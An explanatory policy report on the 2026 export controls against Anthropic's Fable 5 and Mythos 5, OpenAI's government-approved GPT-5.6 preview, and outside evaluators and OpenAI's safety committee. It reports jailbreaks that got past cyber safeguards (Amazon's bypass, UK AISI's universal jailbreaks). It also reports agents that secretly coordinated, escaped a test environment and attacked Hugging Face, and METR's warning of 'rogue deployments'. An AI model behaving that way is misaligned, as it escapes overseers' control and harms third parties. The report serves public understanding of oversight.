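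Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding on Thursday 11 June, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so the company may not have acted entirely on its own initiative.

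On Friday, officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told him he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, later wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. White House officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation and turned to export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal and did not get one, but they disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and how serious the fault was.

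At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to send either model abroad or to make it available to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the national security concern.

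### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using the models. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check this when users logged in. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago.

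Greenberg Traurig points out that many people also use a model through another company's software. If a firm in Ohio had built Fable 5 into a programming tool for its staff in India, Anthropic might have seen only an American customer's account. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no time to build a system for checking users, so it turned the models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

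Anthropic knew which partners were using Mythos 5, so they should have been easier to screen. But large companies and research bodies employ foreigners, and every partner would have had to keep those employees away from the model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

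The order was meant to keep the models from foreign intelligence services. The NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, also lost access to it, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

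Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The permission also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. For the next four days, the government decided which named institutions could use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

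The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

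The government still had a role in choosing Mythos 5's users after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it would keep coordinating with officials before giving the model to its remaining partners in the United States and abroad.

### What the government feared

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks stressed the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In the letter itself, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

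Semafor's sources said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

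On the day of the order, an official gave Axios another reason for it, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The White House gave a similar reason when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI.

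Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one was decisive. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with better safeguards and cut off an untrustworthy partner. But if the government needed time to strengthen its own systems, no change Anthropic made to Fable 5 would have helped.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that the work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

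### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, though Anthropic considered all three less capable than Fable 5. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

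Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and came to a similar view. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This contradicts press accounts, summarised by Mayer Brown, that the bypass unlocked abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. Moussouris thinks the model did ordinary defensive work, which Anthropic could not prevent without making the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she also serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising.

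The tests are good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence of what the bypass might have achieved against harder targets, since a strong model and a weak one can both pass an easy test. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The best support for Anthropic's position is its report that CAISI, the government's own testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. But strong safeguards on Fable 5 would not address a concern about who was using Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

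### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass described in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also raises more false alarms when people write or debug ordinary software.

The false alarms occur because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are clearly dangerous. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A user who bypasses the classifier at the edge of the margin gets help that was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic had made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5 and thought the bypass worked only on requests within it.

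By that account, the new classifier did little for security. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The classifier would be more valuable if people could have extended the bypass to more dangerous work, as the government may have believed.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work:

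- It will give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
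- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for the security and evaluation of frontier models.

None of these promises gives the government a right to approve a launch. Anthropic also did not say who decides whether a new model is advanced enough to qualify for early access. Lutnick described the commitments more broadly, writing on 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but he did not explain what this involved.

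Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes rating a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, both sides could have argued on 12 June about something more specific than whether the bypass was "narrow".

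In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked what law allowed officials to obtain changes to a model in this way (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Their questions covered changes that officials request, "formally or informally", while a company faces possible export controls. They also asked how the government records such changes and how a company can present evidence or appeal.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

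The first power comes from 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the Export Control Reform Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, although it had controlled other technologies under the same section through its ordinary process.

The second comes from section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, or serve their purposes. These countries include China, Russia and Venezuela.

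In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves consultation and public notice (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. He said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the departments that review licence applications. The Act mentions such letters as a form of interim control, so Lutnick had some basis for acting quickly, but it is less clear whether he could skip the identification process altogether.

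Both powers also require that export law covers the models and that letting a foreigner use them counts as an export.

### Is a model a controlled technology?

According to Rozenshtein, a model's weights best fit export law's definition of technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. The definition also requires that technology be needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify one. Mayer Brown believes this is the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology.

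The Biden administration put some model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Section 744.22(b) could still cover weights, because it can reach any item under the regulations, even one that no entry describes.

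Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers might count as technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to operate a controlled hacking tool, for example, that answer might need a licence even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested do not yet exist. The theory works best as a reason to block dangerous answers. To justify shutting out all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

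The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Anthropic might have used an exemption for software that is already widely available. That argument would have been awkward to combine with the company's stronger one, that customers use the model remotely and never receive the software.

### Is remote access an export?

Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and companies across the industry had relied on them.

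Congress also appears to have thought the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify powers an agency already has, so this is evidence but not proof.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model might be able to reproduce much of what it can do, which would make the difference between using the model and receiving it less important. The laboratory could do this through distillation, which involves asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way.

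However, Harvard Law Review points to a similar case in which the regulations do not follow this reasoning. Giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The bureau also said in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

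The bureau's later rule on computer chips also fits the older view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published in November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. It requires a licence to send chips to those data centres or transfer them there, so the requirement applies to hardware that crosses a border or changes hands. The rule shows how officials can restrict remote use without treating every online session as an export, though it does not prove that the bureau lacks power over remote access to models.

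### Can a rule about certain countries cover the world?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls the use of this provision for a worldwide ban unprecedented.

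A defender of the order could answer that spies hide their identity, so a rule limited to Chinese users would achieve little against a Chinese intelligence officer using an account in Singapore. This is a reasonable argument for controls in places where people are likely to pass the models on. It is harder to apply to a hospital in Britain or a member of Anthropic's staff, unless officials had some reason to suspect them. The emerging-technology power is not similarly tied to particular countries, so it better supports a worldwide rule, but to use it the government must still show that remote access is an export.

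The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the general case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026). Export law has always covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Urgency can explain why officials acted before they had every fact, but it does not give them powers that Congress withheld.

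The order's legal justification was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. On 15 June, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which examined the two provisions Lutnick cited, found the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

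Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate economic sanctions law protects from certain controls. The first argument was probably more important, because it is one of the few challenges to an export decision that courts will still hear.

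No judge ruled on the question, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". As in the American encryption suits and the Dutch bird flu case, the government gave way on the immediate dispute before the courts finished.

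An agency can therefore avoid a court ruling by lifting an order quickly, and can use the same legal theory again later. Anthropic's customers had good reason to welcome the end of the controls, but lifting them left the next developer with no ruling to rely on.

### What a request means after June

The order was binding because Lutnick used a statutory licensing power, backed by criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users until the government granted a licence or lifted the requirement, however long that took. In practice, this let the Commerce Department block a model that the public was already using.

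No second order of this kind against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. One could still exist, because is-informed letters are private, unlike published rules. The public learned of the first order within hours because Anthropic announced it and hundreds of millions of people could have noticed that the model was gone. A letter about an unreleased model could stay secret much longer.

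Officials have continued to mention the power to restrict exports. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward for review. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order. He also expected industry-wide rules and presented the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards them (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, suggested that export controls could restrain AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

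A company can still decline the executive order's voluntary review, but Kessler's answer means it cannot assume the government will take no further action.

Taking part in a review does not guarantee that a model will stay available either. CEPA points out that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, and that the government disabled it anyway after a complaint from another company. A developer may reasonably wonder what it gains by cooperating if officials can reverse themselves three days after release. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, feared that the order would discourage companies from being open with the government about their models.

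The threat also has limits, because carrying it out hurt the government too. The order cut off the NSA and American companies, and politicians in Europe cited it as a reason to depend less on American AI. The five senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. Officials might hesitate to cut off a widely used product again. Intervening before a launch is less risky for them, because no customer yet depends on the model and few people know what it offers. On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected institutions, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

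## The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models. Sol is the strongest, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to launch them with only a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had come three days after their launch.

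### From briefings to a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company knew it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect that officials would approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20.

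The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President on science. On 24 June, Altman told employees that OpenAI would begin with a limited preview because the government had asked for one, as The Information first reported. Anthropic had also started with selected partners when it introduced Mythos in April, but that was its own decision.

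Altman discussed the model the same day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic. Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder, even though the company had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release and agreed to what two White House offices wanted.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Published tests give this description some support. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. UK AISI found that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had done about as well as Sol on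 a 32-step attack in May.

The security company Irregular, however, found Sol equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks, and GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. OpenAI rated Sol's cyber capabilities below "critical" because Sol found flaws in web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Officials had some reason to look closely at the model, but these results don't settle whether it was too dangerous for a general launch.

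### Approval customer by customer

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. They could use the models in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or build them into their own software. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock would also offer access. Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 before the preview. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote in July that he had been testing it for months.

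In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used milder words and described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto, but the memo suggests that officials could keep a customer out. None of these accounts mentions a company that officials rejected.

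Officials asked OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6 at first. They did not ask it to withdraw its older models, so existing customers could keep using those. Neither a written order nor any standard for approving customers has become public. A company that wanted the model could not find out how to qualify or where to appeal if officials refused.

The preview also had no fixed end date. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns, but did not explain what would count as a concern. In principle, officials could have kept extending the preview for as long as OpenAI cooperated.

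### The clearance in July

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the process, according to Quartz.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced its launch date that night. Axios published the story on 8 July. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

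A White House official objected to the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, pointing to the ban on mandatory licensing in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The statement is correct about OpenAI's legal position, since no law required the company to wait. But it describes events poorly, because OpenAI restricted its launch at officials' request and opened it to everyone once they had finished testing. The statement also addresses only permission to release a model, not the approval of individual customers.

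### Further than the executive order

Trump had signed the order a little over three weeks before the preview. The framework and the benchmark were not ready, so GPT-5.6 could not have been a covered frontier model in June. Officials relied on their own judgment that it resembled Mythos, and OpenAI had no published threshold to check that judgment against.

The timing also differed from the order, which places the 30-day review before other trusted partners receive a model. CAISI was still testing GPT-5.6 after the partners had it, so the review delayed the public launch, for which the order sets no timetable.

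The order lets companies and officials choose early partners together, so some discussion of names was to be expected. But it does not provide for restricting a model to those partners until the government is satisfied. Quartz concluded that the "government-curated access list" went beyond the voluntary review Trump had set out. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean officials broke the order. The order bans only mandatory licensing, and OpenAI had agreed to an informal request.

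OpenAI presented the preview as a stopgap, needed because the government had announced a review process but not yet built one. On this account, a finished framework would make such improvised requests unnecessary. Officials completed the framework in August but have not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it limits approval of individual customers.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

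OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

That last explanation suggests that OpenAI did not feel entirely free to refuse. Launching immediately would have been the quickest path to broad availability unless refusing the request was likely to bring a longer delay. OpenAI had the recent example of Anthropic, whose two newest models were still offline when Altman spoke to Lutnick.

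Critics saw a licensing system forming without a law to establish it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the regime "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also report concern that officials could favour some companies over others, and that those who lost out would have no legal remedy.

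OpenAI would probably have briefed officials and accepted some staging of the launch even without the threat of an export order. According to Axios' source, the company was working with officials on the release before the action against Anthropic. It also had other reasons to stay on good terms with them. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Fear of an export order better explains why OpenAI let the government approve individual customers, a condition it had not expected and openly disliked.

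In September, Altman told Axios that the review process for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was voluntary, but that "we of course did it."

### What the delay cost

The case for the delay is that testing a model that might help hackers is worth a two-week wait. Altman himself came close to making this argument in a CNBC interview on the day of the public release. He said that a company that wants broad access to powerful models has to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

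The true delay may have been shorter than 13 days. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks on the model by human testers before the general launch. It is unclear whether the company would have done those tests first if nobody had asked it to wait. If it would have, the government's review ran alongside work that would have taken the same time.

Still, the wait put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July, so for eight days it could sell its best public model to anyone, while OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to approved companies. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch. Security teams outside the approved companies had to wait too. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, which would mean that the delay hurt defenders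 more than attackers.

### What the testing changed

Altman told CNBC that officials "would test and find things". OpenAI fixed some of them, defended others as good behaviour, and made "many changes", but Fortune (2026) pointed out that Altman did not describe the changes. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

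OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, at each stage of the launch. Neither the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) has a section on CAISI's tests, though the GPT-5.5 card had one. No finding by the American reviewers has become public, and OpenAI has not credited them with any particular fix or changed safeguard.

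In the July card, OpenAI added that it was taking a more conservative approach and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because the comparison is with earlier models, it does not show whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards between June and July. One measurement that appears in both cards hardly changed. The system that monitors conversations caught 81.6 per cent of the risky cybersecurity examples in OpenAI's test set in June and 80.6 per cent in July.

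OpenAI also described new restrictions on its programme that gives vetted security professionals access to more sensitive abilities. Individual members would have to turn on stronger account security, and the company was taking further steps to keep out high-risk organisations and users in high-risk countries. Neither measure appears in the June card's description of the programme. Both would suit a government worried about foreign spies, but OpenAI gave no reason for them.

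The clearest published fixes came from several rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before the public launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

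Four private testing organisations had also been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI said it dealt with everything they found before launch. Their work began three weeks before the preview, so the government's request did not cause it. The later launch probably gave them and UK AISI more time, which would be a benefit even if CAISI found nothing important.

Altman's account of "many changes" is plausible, but he had good reason to praise officials whose cooperation he would need for the next model. It is also impossible to judge how serious the faults were. The changes may have fixed a dangerous fault or merely adjusted how the model answered a few borderline questions. OpenAI's account of the British tests shows that a company can publish the general results of such work without giving attackers instructions. The need to keep methods secret is therefore a weak explanation for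 OpenAI's silence on CAISI's findings. A more likely explanation is that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order.

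## Auditors, outside evaluators and safety committees

Private organisations and governments tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch. The publicly known agreements between developers and private testers give the testers no say over a launch date. OpenAI also answers to a committee that can halt a release. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

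### What evaluators' contracts allow

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known private evaluators. Apollo mainly tests whether models deceive the people who train and use them. METR studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. It has also described its dealings with companies in some detail.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and an allowance of tokens, the units in which developers measure use. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies still support it in kind. It also tests some models without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but it can do this only after release.

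In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies, METR got technical access to each company's models and non-public information about what the models could do, how well aligned they were and how the company controlled them. It then wrote a private report for each company. Testers could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts about the project.

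Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some evaluation reports to the developer for approval. The pilot agreements gave the four companies no such right over the public industry-wide report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could still decide which of their non-public evidence METR used, so a company could keep readers from seeing a fact that supported METR's conclusion. METR calls the new terms a meaningful improvement but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

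METR scheduled its assessment independently of model launches. It published the report in May and ran a second exercise from August to October, as listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. SecureBio, by contrast, tested GPT-6.2 Astra just before its launch. METR's schedule suits its main concern, which is what models might do inside a company before anyone outside can use them. But because no particular launch depends on METR finishing, the review is unlikely to delay one, even informally.

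### What the evaluators found

The main finding of METR's pilot was that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment". The *Progress Report* (2026) uses this term for a group of agents that run by themselves without people knowing.

Events at OpenAI soon gave this warning some support. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using an improvised message board but had not understood its significance. The incident differed somewhat from the danger METR had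 described, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, but it showed that large numbers of agents could coordinate for weeks before the company understood what they were doing.

METR gave its detailed findings to each of the four companies privately, so it is hard to tell what they changed after the pilot. More is public about an earlier review, of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Before OpenAI published the models' weights in August 2025, METR made recommendations about the experiments the company used to judge their dangers. Advice of this kind matters most before the weights are out, but METR did not release a summary of it and of OpenAI's follow-up until October, more than two months after people could download the models.

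METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage, most recently for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. For the first review, in 2025, METR read the unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. These reviews resemble audits because METR checks the company's evidence and reasoning and leaves most of the testing to the company.

In the clearest recorded change after a private test, OpenAI voluntarily replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had done badly on SecureBio's DNA-screening test. If a developer ignores such a finding, the evaluator can publish what its contract allows or refuse to work with the company again, but it can't stop the release.

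### What OpenAI's committee may halt

OpenAI began as a charity, and a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business. In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Sam Altman left the committee.

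A year later OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI wanted assurance that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities under state law, would not oppose the change. They gave it in October 2025 in return for commitments, several of which protect the committee. State officials thus used general charity law to secure a check on the release of AI models.

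Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. The memorandum sets no time limit on a halt, so the committee can block a release as well as delay it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. The California memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

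The committee's power over earlier stages is less clear. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with a release. The contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI has also not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

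The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a power that covered only releases would not have prevented it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

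### How independent the committee is

In November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter sat only on the foundation's board, while the other three were also directors of the company, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most important roles*. One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. The committee counts as an outside party in that none of its members reports to OpenAI's managers, but most of them also help to run the business it checks.

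The attorneys general tried to deal with this by limiting what directors may consider when they decide on safety and security. On these issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' interests. On most other matters, the same directors must weigh those interests. The agreement requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but training cannot guarantee that they will set aside revenue plans they have approved when they make safety decisions.

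The foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It held 26 per cent of the company after the reorganisation and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards early release. Although the group campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, the incentive it describes comes from the terms of the deal.

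A lack of staff may limit the committee more than conflicts of interest do. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. Such a committee depends heavily on what the company's staff choose to show it.

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He is the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board, and he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano can judge technical evidence himself, which makes the committee less dependent on the company's summaries, but adding one part-time member does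 not replace a staff.

### What the attorneys general learn and can enforce

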